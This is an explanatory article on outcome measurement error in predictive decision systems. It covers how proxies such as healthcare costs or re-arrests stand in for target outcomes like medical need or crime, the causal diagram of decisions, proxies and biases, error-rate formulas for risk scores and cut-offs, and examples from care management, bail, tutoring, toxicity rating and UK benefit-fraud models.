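# Target outcomes and their proxies: outcome measurement error in predictive decision systems

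## What a model predicts and what decision-makers want to know

Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the recorded outcome used in its place. It matters when hospitals, courts, schools, banks and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets treatment, bail, tutoring, a loan or a caseworker's visit. Developers build these models from records of past cases, so the models can predict only recorded outcomes. For example, a court wants to know who will commit another crime but has records of arrests, and a school wants to know who has learned the material but has test scores. Research on the problem draws on statistics, social science measurement theory, and causal inference, which is the study of what would happen if someone acted differently.

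Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes as giving chronically ill people access to specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits. Places are scarce, so providers and insurers use a model to rank patients and give priority to those at the top. They want to rank by medical need, but widely used models predict patients' future healthcare costs instead. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that costs are easy to find in billing records, and that the people who use them assume they track need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one such model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, and much of the later research returns to their case.

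Liu and colleagues see the choice of cost as a natural consequence of how institutions produce data, since hospitals collect a great deal of it to support insurance billing. Using cost as a proxy for illness has some basis, because sick people tend to use more care. But cost also depends on whether the patient ever reached a doctor. Two patients with the same illness will run up different costs if one has good insurance and a clinic nearby and the other has neither.

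### From records to a risk score

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely some outcome is for one person. Write X for what the hospital knows about a patient when it has to decide: age, diagnoses, earlier visits, earlier bills. Statisticians call these covariates, and machine-learning researchers call them features. Write Y for the outcome that the hospital later records, and suppose for simplicity that Y is 1 if the patient's costs over the next year are high and 0 if they are not. The model has to estimate

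R(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the probability of high costs among patients whose covariates have the values x. If Y is an amount in dollars, the score estimates the average amount for such patients.

Developers get the estimate from past patients, for whom they have both X and Y. A typical learning algorithm starts with an arbitrary rule for turning X into a score, measures how far the scores are from the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the rule slightly to shrink the gap. After many rounds of this, the rule reflects whatever patterns link X and Y, such as the tendency of patients with kidney disease and three emergency visits to cost a lot. The developers then test the rule on patients whose records they held back, to check that it works on people it was not fitted to.

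The score informs a decision, D, usually through a cut-off. In the simplest case, the hospital enrols a patient (D = 1) if the score exceeds some value t, and otherwise does not (D = 0). The budget may determine the cut-off. If a programme has 200 places for 10,000 patients, the hospital sets t so that 2 per cent of them score above it. The hospital may also choose t by weighing the harm of enrolling someone who did not need the help against the harm of passing over someone who did. Often a doctor or official sees the score and makes the final choice.

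The algorithm fits the rule to recorded costs, and the test on held-back patients also compares the rule's predictions with recorded costs. Neither step uses medical need, so a model can do very well on the test and still rank patients incorrectly by need.

### The outcome that nobody records

Social scientists call medical need a latent construct, an abstraction that people use to describe the world but cannot measure directly. Other examples are intelligence, socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. Researchers have to infer these constructs from things they can observe, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress how many assumptions even a simple inference requires. The assumptions that link recorded data to the construct make up a measurement model. For example, an agency that uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status has to assume some relation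 between the two. The crudest assumption is that they are equal, which leaves out wealth, education and occupation. The agency also has to assume that its income figures are correct. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system miscalculated claimants' income, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Jacobs and Wallach cite. The system added up wages over a rolling one-month period, so a claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month.

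Developers who train a model on costs and treat the result as a score for need have adopted a measurement model too, even if they never wrote it down. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, make this point about every predictive model that supports decisions. They add that nobody can learn the measurement model from past data the way an algorithm learns a risk score, because the construct is missing from the data. The hospital, for example, wants to enrol the patients who would benefit most. It makes two assumptions, either of which could be wrong: that these patients have the greatest need, and that the patients with the greatest need cost the most.

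The outcome of interest can also be a concrete event, such as a heart attack or a burglary. But doctors may never diagnose the heart attack, and the burglary may never lead to an arrest.

The *target outcome*, written Y*, is the outcome decision-makers care about. It can be latent or concrete, and usually no data set contains it. The *proxy*, written Y, is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict instead. Besides cost as a proxy for need, the examples Guerdan and colleagues mention include re-arrest for recidivism, loan default for creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

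When the target outcome and its proxy are both yes-or-no, two numbers describe how often the proxy is wrong. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 have high medical need.

| | High need (Y* = 1) | No high need (Y* = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cost (Y = 1) | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Low cost (Y = 0) | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *proxy false positive rate*, α, is the share of patients without high need whom the proxy records as having it. Here that is 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. The *proxy false negative rate*, β, is the share of patients with high need whom the proxy misses, here 5 of 20, or 25 per cent. If we ignore for now which decision the patient received, α = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0) and β = P(Y = 0 | Y* = 1) in the notation of *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023).

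α and β compare the recorded outcome with the truth, whereas the error rates developers usually report for a model compare its predictions with the recorded outcome. α and β therefore don't depend on the model. Of the 23 high-cost patients, 8 (35 per cent) do not have high need. α is far lower because it divides the same 8 patients by everyone without high need, a much larger group. The totals are close, since 23 patients have high costs and 20 have high need, but the proxy is wrong about 13 people.

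A hospital's own files supply only the numbers in the right-hand column, 23 and 77. Filling in the rest of the table requires knowledge from outside those files.

The phrase "target variable" is ambiguous in this literature because it is used for both outcomes. In *Ground(less) Truth* it means Y*, the outcome that nobody records. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, an interview study with data scientists, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) use it for the proxy, the label that a team constructs from its data and trains a model on. "Target outcome" avoids this ambiguity, and *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* already uses it. Notation also varies. That paper writes the decision as T, while most of the others use D, and Liu and colleagues write the outcome of interest as a plain Y.

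### Causal diagrams and potential outcomes

Whether a proxy misleads depends on how the data came about. Researchers often draw their assumptions about this process as a causal diagram, in which each variable is a point, or node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first has a direct effect on the second, so changing the first could change the second even if everything else in the diagram were held fixed. In the hospital case, the arrow Y* → Y means that illness produces bills. The arrows D → Y* and D → Y represent the effects of enrolment, which may improve a patient's health while raising their costs.

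An arrow doesn't show how large an effect is, or whether it helps or harms. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect. Some diagrams also use lines without arrowheads for connections whose direction is unknown or varies between settings. For example, a patient's covariates X may contribute to a disease, but an undetected disease may equally have produced the medical history that makes up X. Once every line has a direction, following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point.

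The arrows out of D call for one more idea. A potential outcome is the outcome a person would have under one particular decision, whether or not anyone took that decision. With two possible decisions, each patient has two potential target outcomes, Y*₀ without enrolment and Y*₁ with it, and likewise two potential proxies, Y₀ and Y₁. (Some authors write Y(0) and Y(1).) The decision determines which of the two proxies reaches the files:

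Y = D · Y₁ + (1 − D) · Y₀.

In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, a care management programme turns away a patient, who then has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses, so Y*₀ = 1 and Y₀ = 0. Had the programme enrolled the patient, the extra care would have prevented the attack, but a doctor would have mistakenly diagnosed one, so Y*₁ = 0 and Y₁ = 1. The medical record contains only one of these four values, Y₀ = 0. It looks like the record of a healthy person whom the programme was right to turn away, even though enrolment would have prevented a heart attack.

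The difference between Y*₁ and Y*₀ is the effect of the decision on this patient. Nobody can observe it, even with perfect diagnosis, because a patient cannot both join the programme and stay out of it. Researchers therefore estimate average effects over groups. They use either trials that assign the decision randomly or ordinary records, in which case they assume that people who received different decisions are comparable after accounting for X.

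### Where the question came from

The question took its present form over roughly a decade, partly in response to an optimistic argument about prediction. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) pointed out that empirical policy research mostly concerned cause and effect, and argued that an important class of policy problems needs good prediction instead. They opened with two toy examples. A policymaker facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance has to know whether dancing causes rain. Another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, and machine learning is good at forecasts.

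In the umbrella case, rain is easy to observe, so past records capture what the policymaker cares about, and carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. A care management programme differs on both points. Its records show bills, but the hospital cares about need, and enrolment is supposed to change the patient's health. This does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues, who claimed only that this class of problems exists and matters, but it is difficult to decide which real problems belong to the class. Guerdan and colleagues say this framing led to the practice of training models to predict observed outcomes as well as possible, without considering how decisions affected those outcomes.

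Two of the four authors, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), soon warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure both the outcome and the covariates imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on such data can reproduce or even magnify existing errors. They were concerned, for example, about using medical records as a proxy for stroke. A stroke enters the records only if the patient seeks care and a doctor recognises it, so a model trained on the records partly predicts who seeks care as well as who has strokes.

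Jacobs and Wallach gave the problem a general vocabulary in their 2021 conference paper. They argued that many of the harms in the literature on unfair algorithms come directly from mismatches between a construct and how people chose to measure it. They borrowed the idea of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept its users have in mind, from psychology, education and political science. They insisted that validity is always a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence.

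That still left the umbrella example's other simplification, that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. Luke Guerdan, Amanda Coston, Kenneth Holstein and Zhiwei Steven Wu, all then at Carnegie Mellon University, addressed both measurement error and the decision's effect on the outcome in two papers for the same conference in 2023. *Ground(less) Truth* uses a causal diagram to relate measurement error to four other problems with labels, which it groups under the term "target variable bias". *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* gives the mathematics for cases where the decision affects both the target outcome and the proxy. A proxy can then have one pair of error rates, α₀ and β₀, for people the programme turns away and another, α₁ and β₁, for people it enrols. For example, enrolled patients see nurses and doctors more often, so the same state of health can lead to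 a larger bill.

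## The causal diagram of outcomes, proxies and decisions

*Ground(less) Truth* combines these elements in one causal diagram for working out what could be wrong with a given set of labels. To design it, Guerdan and colleagues reviewed documented problems in courts, child welfare, medicine and hiring. They sketched candidate diagrams, then looked for cases that did not fit, with help from researchers in other fields. The final diagram represents a family of diagrams, because some of its connections differ between settings.

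### Nodes and arrows

The diagram has six nodes. X is the recorded information that the model uses, often from administrative files such as medical records or lending histories. Z is information available to the human decision-maker but not to the model, such as a test result a doctor has just read or something a social worker heard by telephone that was never entered in a database. The decision-maker may also miss part of X, because the files are too long to read or because their organisation restricts access to them.

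The decision D has two parts, the human decision D_H and the algorithm's prediction D_A. Before an organisation adopts a model, D consists of D_H alone. Afterwards, a person may decide after seeing the prediction, or software may combine the two parts, for example by deciding some cases automatically and sending the rest to a person. The last two nodes are the target outcome Y* and the proxy Y.

X has arrows to both parts of the decision, but Z has an arrow only to D_H, because the model doesn't receive Z. The arrow from Y* to Y means that the target outcome affects what is recorded, as illness affects medical bills. D has arrows to both Y* and Y, because a decision can change the outcome, the record of it, or both. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, similarly distinguishes noisy measurements from "noisy agitators", which disturb the quantity itself.

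There is some evidence that enrolment in care management affects recorded costs directly (D → Y). In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed the cost proxy from Obermeyer and colleagues' audit. Its false positive rate was 0.37 in the full population and 0.64 among enrolled patients, while its false negative rate was 0.38 in the full population and 0.13 among enrolled patients. So at a given level of need, enrolled patients had high costs more often, as would be expected if closer supervision raised costs. But the programme used predicted costs to select patients, so it may have enrolled people who would have had high costs anyway. That explanation requires only an arrow from X to D and a connection between X and Y, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from the error rates alone.

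The connections between X or Z and the two outcomes have no arrowheads because their direction varies between tasks. If the outcome comes first and the decision also affects it, the arrows can form a loop, which is not allowed in a causal diagram. For example, an undetected disease shapes the medical history, the history shapes the decision, and the decision changes the disease. Guerdan and colleagues require one of the connections to be absent in such cases. Splitting Y* into the disease before the decision and the disease after it would also remove the loop, but their diagram has a single node for both.

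### Decisions that change the outcome and decisions that don't

The arrows from D to Y* and Y exist in some tasks and not in others, which gives two regimes. An outcome is *decision-dependent* if the decision informed by the model can change it. Medical treatment and tutoring are meant to make a bad outcome less likely. A loan or release on bail is an opportunity, and the bank or court wants to know how the person would behave if they got it.

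A *decision-independent* outcome stays the same whatever anyone decides. Examples from experiments include the nutrients in a meal and the number of jellybeans in a picture. Labels from human annotators are usually decision-independent too.

Liu and colleagues explain the practical difference by comparing the umbrella decision with a doctor's decision about whether to prescribe a drug. Anyone with old weather records can work out how carrying an umbrella would have turned out on each past day, including days when they left it at home, but a doctor can't work out from old medical records how untreated patients would have fared on the drug.

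The regime depends on the task as well as its subject. Guerdan and colleagues classify one experiment on house prices as decision-independent because participants' guesses could not influence past sales. They concede that an online property site's published estimates might well affect prices.

### Five biases

Guerdan and colleagues find five sources of target variable bias in the diagram, each with its own sub-graph.

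| Bias | What happens | Part of the diagram | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The proxy differs systematically from the target outcome. | Y* → Y | Both |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes in the training data. | D → Y* and D → Y | Decision-dependent |
| Selective labels | The data contain outcomes only for people who received one of the possible decisions. | D → Y* and D → Y, with the outcome under the other decision missing | Decision-dependent |
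| Selection bias | Past decision-makers favoured some kinds of people, who are then over-represented in the outcome data. | X → D and Z → D_H, continuing to Y* and Y | Decision-dependent |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. | Z → D_H, with Z also connected to Y* and Y | Decision-dependent |

Epidemiologists usually work with a shorter list. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* sorts biases into selection, confounding and measurement. Intervention effects are not on the list because the effect of the treatment is what researchers in a medical study want to estimate. It becomes a bias only when someone trains a model on the outcomes as if nobody had treated the patients. Selective labels are not listed separately because they are a form of selection.

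The five biases therefore overlap, and the last column of the table is slightly oversimplified. Guerdan and colleagues say that selection bias can cause trouble wherever people collect data non-randomly. For instance, a set of comments for annotation could over-represent one website, even though no decision affects how toxic the comments are. The decision-dependent regime adds a path from selection to the outcomes.

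Selective labels also do not fit neatly into the two regimes. Detaining a defendant before trial prevents them from missing a court date, so an arrow from D to Y* makes sense. But a diagnostic test reveals a disease without causing or curing it, so the decision to test affects what enters the data but does not change Y*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which concerns the prediction of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related conditions) from electrocardiograms, compares its problem to "verification bias" in diagnostic medicine, where researchers know the true disease status only of patients selected for a definitive test. Guerdan and colleagues' diagram has no separate node for whether anyone recorded the outcome, so a user has to represent this case by keeping D → Y and deleting D → Y*.

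In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) checked 14 benchmark data sets from research on fair machine learning, each tied to a concrete decision, for proxy labels, selection bias, and other policies of the same organisation that affect the outcome. A bank that predicts repayment, for example, also sets the interest rate, which changes how likely the borrower is to repay. By their assessment, every data set had at least one of the three problems, and about 60 per cent had all three.

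### When unseen information helps and when it harms

Z is information that the model lacks, and whether its absence does damage depends largely on the regime. In the house-price experiment, the experimenters withheld three of eight features from the model but showed all eight to the participants. The missing features made the model less accurate, but their absence did not distort the prices it learned from, since nobody's guess affected a sale. Participants could use the three extra features to correct the model's prediction. Guerdan and colleagues see this as an opportunity for people and models to complement each other.

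With a decision-dependent outcome, Z has already affected the training data. Suppose judges release defendants with long criminal records only when something in court reassures them, such as a relative who offers a place to live. Police then re-arrest few of these defendants. The model learns that people with long records are seldom re-arrested after release, but its training data do not include the relatives' offers, so it will underestimate the risk for other defendants with long records.

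The distortion can even make a model treat a reassuring sign as evidence of higher risk. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* describes how this could happen with electrocardiograms. When a patient's trace looks normal, a doctor might order further tests only if other evidence strongly suggests heart disease. Disease is then common among tested patients with normal traces, and a model trained on tested patients may associate a normal trace with higher risk. The association does not hold among untested patients.

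*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is about patients who have had a cardiac arrest. Doctors may withdraw life support from patients they expect not to recover, and then nobody can find out whether those patients would have recovered. The labels therefore depend on the same kind of prognosis that the model is supposed to assist, and possibly also on things the doctors noticed at the bedside but didn't record. Common methods for filling in the missing outcomes assume that the recorded data capture everything relevant to the decision, which is hard to defend here.

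Guerdan and colleagues present Z as a threat in one regime and an opportunity in the other, but it can be both at once when outcomes are decision-dependent. Z threatens the model's training and any test that compares its scores with past outcomes. It is also an opportunity, because the judge who knows about the relative still knows more than the model about the next defendant.

### Measurement first, then prediction

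The diagram describes how the training data arose. For the work of building a model from those data, Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two steps. Developers first construct a stand-in for the target outcome from whatever they have on record:

Ŷ* = F_m[X, Z_r, D, Y].

Here F_m is the measurement model, and Ŷ* is what Guerdan and colleagues call the "measurement hypothesis". Y may be one proxy or several. Z_r is the part of Z that developers can use but the finished model can't. It might include race or gender, if these are available during development but can't legally be used in the decision.

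In the second step an algorithm learns to predict the stand-in from the information available when someone has to decide:

Ŷ = F_p[X, D].

In most systems F_p uses X alone. D appears only where a person gives an opinion first and the software takes it into account.

In the care management case, F_m returns the proxy unchanged, so Ŷ* = Y. A hospital that combined bills with laboratory results would have a different F_m, even if it used the same learning algorithm for the second step.

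Developers can check F_p on held-out patients, whose records contain everything needed to calculate Ŷ*. They can't check F_m this way, because Y* is missing from the held-out records too. Even a model that predicted high costs perfectly would be wrong about the need of 13 of the hypothetical 100 patients. Ten times as many patients would make F_p more precise, but evidence about F_m would still have to come from elsewhere, such as other proxies or an argument about construct validity.

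*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) spells out the measurement model in much more detail, with separate nodes for the true outcome, the biased record and two sets of hidden factors. Content factors drive the true outcome, while bias factors distort the record and may vary from place to place. Additional proxies, which the bias must not affect, help to separate the two sets. Wind speed might play this role for storm damage, if some counties under-report damage but weather stations everywhere measure wind in the same way. The true outcome is then a kind of potential outcome, the value the record would have had without the bias. This F_m is more realistic than Ŷ* = Y, but it still rests on an assumption that held-out data can't confirm, which is that the additional proxies are free of the bias.

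### What earlier methods took for granted

Guerdan and colleagues worked out which F_m each of a range of earlier methods uses. The table gives their main findings.

| Type of method | Stand-in for the target outcome | Key assumption | Bias addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining human and model judgement (five methods) | The proxy | Y* = Y | None |
| Learning from expert agreement | The experts' decision where they are consistent, the proxy elsewhere | Consistent experts are right | Measurement error, selection bias |
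| Using differences between decision-makers | The proxy | Decision-makers accept people at different rates | Selection bias |
| Counterfactual prediction | The potential outcome under one decision | The usual conditions for causal inference | Intervention effects |
| Counterfactual prediction with extra development data | The same, using Z_r | The usual conditions for causal inference | Intervention effects, confounding |
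| Correcting noisy labels | The proxy, with assumed patterns of error | Conditions that make the error rates recoverable | Measurement error |
| Latent class analysis | Several proxies | The proxies are independent of one another once Y* is known | Measurement error |

The five methods in the first row come from research on how people and models can work together. Some send each case to the person or the model, whichever is likely to do better, and one adapts the model's output to how people think. All of them count a decision as correct if it matches the proxy. That is harmless when the task is to count jellybeans. But in a bail case, a judge who correctly predicted a crime that the police never discovered would be counted as wrong, and the method might learn to rely less on that judge.

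Guerdan and colleagues argue that few methods address several biases together, and the rest of the table supports this. Methods that allow for the effects of decisions generally assume the recorded outcome is accurate, so they treat a person's estimated risk of re-arrest if released as their risk of committing a crime. Methods that correct measurement error generally ignore the effects of decisions. Learning from expert agreement partly addresses both problems, but it assumes that experts are right wherever they agree, and experts can share a prejudice.

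### Bail, tutoring and toxic comments

Anyone using the diagram has to say what each node stands for in the task at hand and then decide which arrows exist.

For **bail**, X might contain the defendant's age and criminal record, while Z includes their demeanour in court. D_A is a risk score and D_H is the judge's decision. The target outcome is a new crime before trial, and the proxy is re-arrest. A defendant in jail has little chance to commit another crime, so D affects both outcomes, and all five biases are possible. The court wants to know whether a defendant would commit a new crime if released, which is Y*₁ if D = 1 means release. The records contain at most the proxy, Y₁, and only for defendants who were released.

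If the outcome were failure to appear instead of re-arrest, measurement error should be much smaller, because the court itself records who turns up, but every problem that comes from detention would remain. The decision node also depends partly on defendants' finances. As Liu and colleagues point out, a judge may set money bail, and defendants who can't raise it may stay in jail. If money troubles also make re-arrest more likely and the data contain no information on wealth, those troubles are an unmeasured confounder, even if the judge knew nothing about them.

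A school that allocates **tutoring** wants to find students who would fall behind without help, so the relevant potential outcome is Y*₀, how much a student would learn without a tutor. X holds grades and attendance, Z is what the teacher has noticed in class, and Y is a test score. The two arrows from D are easy to tell apart here. Good tutoring increases learning, which raises the score (D → Y* → Y). Tutoring that only drills old test papers may raise the score while teaching the student little else (D → Y). If the school trains a model on past scores without accounting for who had a tutor, students like those whom tutoring kept from falling behind will appear not to need it.

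Even if every student sits the test, the school cannot observe the score each tutored student would have had without tutoring, or the score each of the others would have had with it. Guerdan and colleagues use "selective labels" broadly enough to include this problem. In the strict sense, the term refers only to missing scores, which the school may not have.

In **rating the toxicity of comments**, X is the text, Y is a set of annotators' ratings and Y* is toxicity as the people who run or use the site understand it. Deleting a comment does not change whether it was toxic, so there is no arrow from D to either outcome. According to Guerdan and colleagues, measurement error is the only one of the five biases that is a concern here. It can be serious, because ratings depend on who the annotators are, how much of the conversation they see and what instructions they receive.

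Developers usually have to turn several ratings into one label, and the rule they choose, such as majority vote, is their F_m. Guerdan and colleagues discuss an alternative, jury learning, in which developers state which groups should judge a comment and how much weight each group gets. A model predicts how individual annotators would rate the comment and combines the predictions using those weights. Developers can't determine whose view of toxicity should count by testing on held-out ratings, but jury learning makes their choice explicit.

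The task would move into the other regime if the site trained its model on users' complaints instead of annotators' ratings. A comment that a moderator deletes within minutes will attract few complaints, however toxic it was, so the decision would affect the proxy. If the target outcome were the distress a comment causes rather than its toxicity, deletion would affect the target outcome as well.

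### Where the diagram stops

Guerdan and colleagues limit the diagram to models that learn to predict a label. It does not cover generative systems, which produce text or images, or models that find clusters in unlabeled data. It also represents a single round of decisions, although a decision can change the features used in later rounds. For example, a defendant who loses a job because of time in jail will have that unemployment recorded in X at the next hearing. Guerdan and colleagues leave such feedback outside their scope. Showing it would require a separate set of nodes for each round.

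The diagram also simplifies X by showing only its recorded values, with no node for the true ones. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* includes diagrams in which an error in one variable affects the measurement of another, or in which two errors have a common cause. Both could matter in health care. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will have few diagnoses in X and low costs in Y, and each will make the other look accurate.

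The diagram also has no node for the decision-maker's other goals, which Guerdan and colleagues discuss as omitted payoffs. They point to an earlier causal diagram by Green and Chen, in which judges weigh risk against considerations such as the defendant's culpability and the value of freedom. Guerdan and colleagues write this influence as Q → D_H in their summary of experiments but omit Q from their main diagram. If two judges agree on the probability that a defendant will commit a crime but disagree about release because one puts more weight on liberty, a perfect measure of Y* would not show which of them decided well.

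## How errors in the proxy distort a prediction

In the causal diagram, the arrow from Y* to Y shows only that the target outcome affects the record. To work out how mistakes in the record affect a risk score, researchers have to assume a pattern for them, and Guerdan and colleagues describe three widely studied ones. Under *uniform error*, mistakes are random and equally likely whether or not the target outcome occurred. Under *class-dependent error*, the proxy misses real cases at one rate and registers false ones at another, but each rate is the same for everyone. Under *feature-dependent error*, the rates depend on a person's characteristics, so one stroke patient may be much more likely than another to get the diagnosis.

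How much the pattern of errors in the proxy matters depends on how an organisation uses the score. A hospital that fills 200 places with the highest-scoring patients only needs the score to rank patients correctly, but one that enrols everyone above a certain risk also needs the predicted probabilities to match how often the target outcome occurs.

### The error formula

Write η*(x) for the true probability of the target outcome among people with covariates x, and η(x) for the probability that the proxy is positive. A model trained on the proxy estimates η(x), which is the R(x) of the hospital example. People can end up with a positive record in two ways. A share η*(x) of them have the target outcome, and the proxy picks it up in 1 − β of those cases. The other 1 − η*(x) do not have it, but the proxy wrongly registers it for a share α of them. Adding the two groups gives

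η(x) = (1 − β) · η*(x) + α · (1 − η*(x)).

The formula holds if α and β are the same for everyone, so it covers class-dependent error, and also uniform error if α = β. Collecting terms turns it into a straight line:

η(x) = α + (1 − α − β) · η*(x).

Suppose the proxy has a false positive rate α of 0.1 and a false negative rate β of 0.4. For people with a true risk of 0.8, the proxy is positive with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. For people with a true risk of 0.2, the probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.2, so their score is correct. This happens because, among 100 such people, the proxy misses 8 of the 20 real cases and adds 8 false ones, which cancel out. Scores are too high for people whose true risk is below 0.2 and too low for those whose true risk is above it.

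The table shows the proxy's probability for several true risks and three pairs of error rates.

| True probability | α = 0.1, β = 0.4 | α = 0.2, β = 0.2 | α = 0.2, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The numbers rise from top to bottom in every column, so the errors preserve the ranking. This is true whenever α + β is less than 1, which Guerdan and colleagues assume in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*. If the sum were exactly 1, everyone would have the same score, and if it were larger, the ranking would be reversed. Even when the sum is below 1, the errors make the ranking harder to learn from a limited number of records. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, the gap between a true risk of 0.8 and one of 0.2 shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, and telling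 the two groups apart with the same confidence takes about five times as many records.

A **cut-off** is more fragile. Suppose a hospital wants to enrol everyone whose true risk is at least 0.5. In the first column of probabilities, a true risk of 0.5 appears as 0.35, so that is where the cut-off belongs. If the hospital leaves it at 0.5, it enrols only people with a true risk of 0.8 or more and passes over everyone between 0.5 and 0.8. In general, a true cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to a proxy cut-off of

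0.5 + (α − β)/2.

When the two error rates are equal, the second term disappears and the cut-off stays where it was.

Guerdan and colleagues observed the same thing in a simulation, where they knew the target outcomes because they had generated them. They kept α + β at 0.4 and varied how much of it came from each rate. When both rates were 0.2, a model trained on the proxy and adjusted for the effect of past decisions classified 75 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 77 per cent for a model trained on the target outcomes. The proxy model's accuracy fell to 51 per cent when all the errors were false negatives (α = 0, β = 0.4) and to 62 per cent when all were false positives. Under the formula, a proxy score of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 0.83 in the false-negative case and 0.17 in the false-positive case. The simulated errors followed the formula exactly, so the experiment shows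 how much a misplaced cut-off can reduce accuracy, but not whether real proxies behave this way.

### Random noise and the single case

Uniform error is simplest when the outcome is a number. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe the classical model from survey research and psychology, in which each observation is the true value plus a random error. In their example, someone who watches three hours of television a day reports two hours when first asked and four the next time. If the errors average zero for every kind of person, a model trained on many such answers still estimates the right averages. This is why Guerdan and colleagues consider uniform error less of a threat than the other two patterns.

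With a yes-or-no outcome, the errors cannot cancel as completely. An error can only turn a 1 into a 0 for someone who has the target outcome, or a 0 into a 1 for someone who doesn't. Equal error rates therefore pull every probability towards 0.5, as the column for α = β = 0.2 shows, and only a cut-off of 0.5 still selects the right people. At those rates, a hospital that wanted to enrol patients with a true risk of at least 0.2 would have to move its cut-off to 0.32. If it left the cut-off at 0.2, every patient would qualify, because no score would be below 0.2.

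Errors that cancel out over thousands of records can still harm individuals. A teacher's value-added score uses pupils' test results to estimate how much that teacher contributes to their progress. Public schools in Washington, D.C., have dismissed teachers based on evaluations that included such scores. Guerdan and colleagues list unwarranted dismissals of teachers among the harms that poor proxies have contributed to.

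Chance alone might produce such a dismissal. Suppose a teacher's pupils have a true gain of 2 points more than average, but each year's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The school dismisses anyone who scores 5 or more points below average. If the errors follow a bell curve, this better-than-average teacher has an 8 per cent chance of dismissal each year. If the school applies the rule every year and the errors are unrelated, about a third of such teachers will lose their jobs within five years. If the school instead waited four years and used the average score, the standard deviation of the error would halve, and the chance of a mistaken dismissal would fall to about 0.3 per cent.

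Averaging removes only the random part of the error. If a school gives the same teacher its most difficult classes every year and the score does not fully account for this, the error will be in the same direction each year.

Chew and colleagues similarly divide errors in human annotators' labels into those caused by the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and one-off lapses from tiredness or distraction. Only the lapses resemble random noise. A sentence like "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" may confuse every annotator, and an annotator without medical training may get the same kind of medical claim wrong each time. Chew and colleagues found signs of all three components in a data set where several people had judged how pairs of sentences relate. They remark that methods for noisy labels often assume random or class-dependent mistakes because researchers understand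 the real mechanisms poorly. The popularity of these assumptions is therefore weak evidence that they are true.

### False positives: mistakes counted as fraud

Fraud is hard to label because it depends on intent. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions trained a fraud-detection model on a proxy that was positive whenever a benefit claim contained an inaccuracy, whether the claimant had lied or made an honest mistake. If the target outcome is fraud, every honest mistake is a false positive in the proxy.

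Suppose that 20 per cent of honest claims contain a mistake and that the proxy misses no fraud (α = 0.2 and β = 0, the last column of the table). A claimant with no chance of committing fraud gets a score of 0.2. If the department wants to investigate claims with at least a 30 per cent chance of fraud, its cut-off score should be 0.44. If it uses 0.3 instead, it will investigate everyone whose true risk is above 12.5 per cent.

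DWP's documents describe the label differently, at least for its best-known model, which screens requests for Universal Credit advances (repayable sums for people waiting for their first benefit payment). In a partly redacted data protection assessment, DWP wrote that it had trained the model on older claims that a fraud investigator had already judged to be advances fraud or not. In its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP describes the label only as "based on historic Advances outcome data" and withholds the details of the training data.

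Coston's description more closely matches what is known about a separate algorithm for housing benefit. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that DWP justified launching the algorithm by citing a pilot in which two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount. That count includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, but DWP used it to judge the pilot and could have trained the algorithm on a different label. The public evidence therefore does not show which of DWP's models, if any, learned from a label that mixed the two.

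Even an investigator's verdict is a proxy for fraud, and so is the measure DWP uses to check the advances model. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a request as correctly flagged if a member of staff then refuses to pay it. The staff don't know which requests the model has flagged, so the flag shouldn't influence them. By this measure, the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample.

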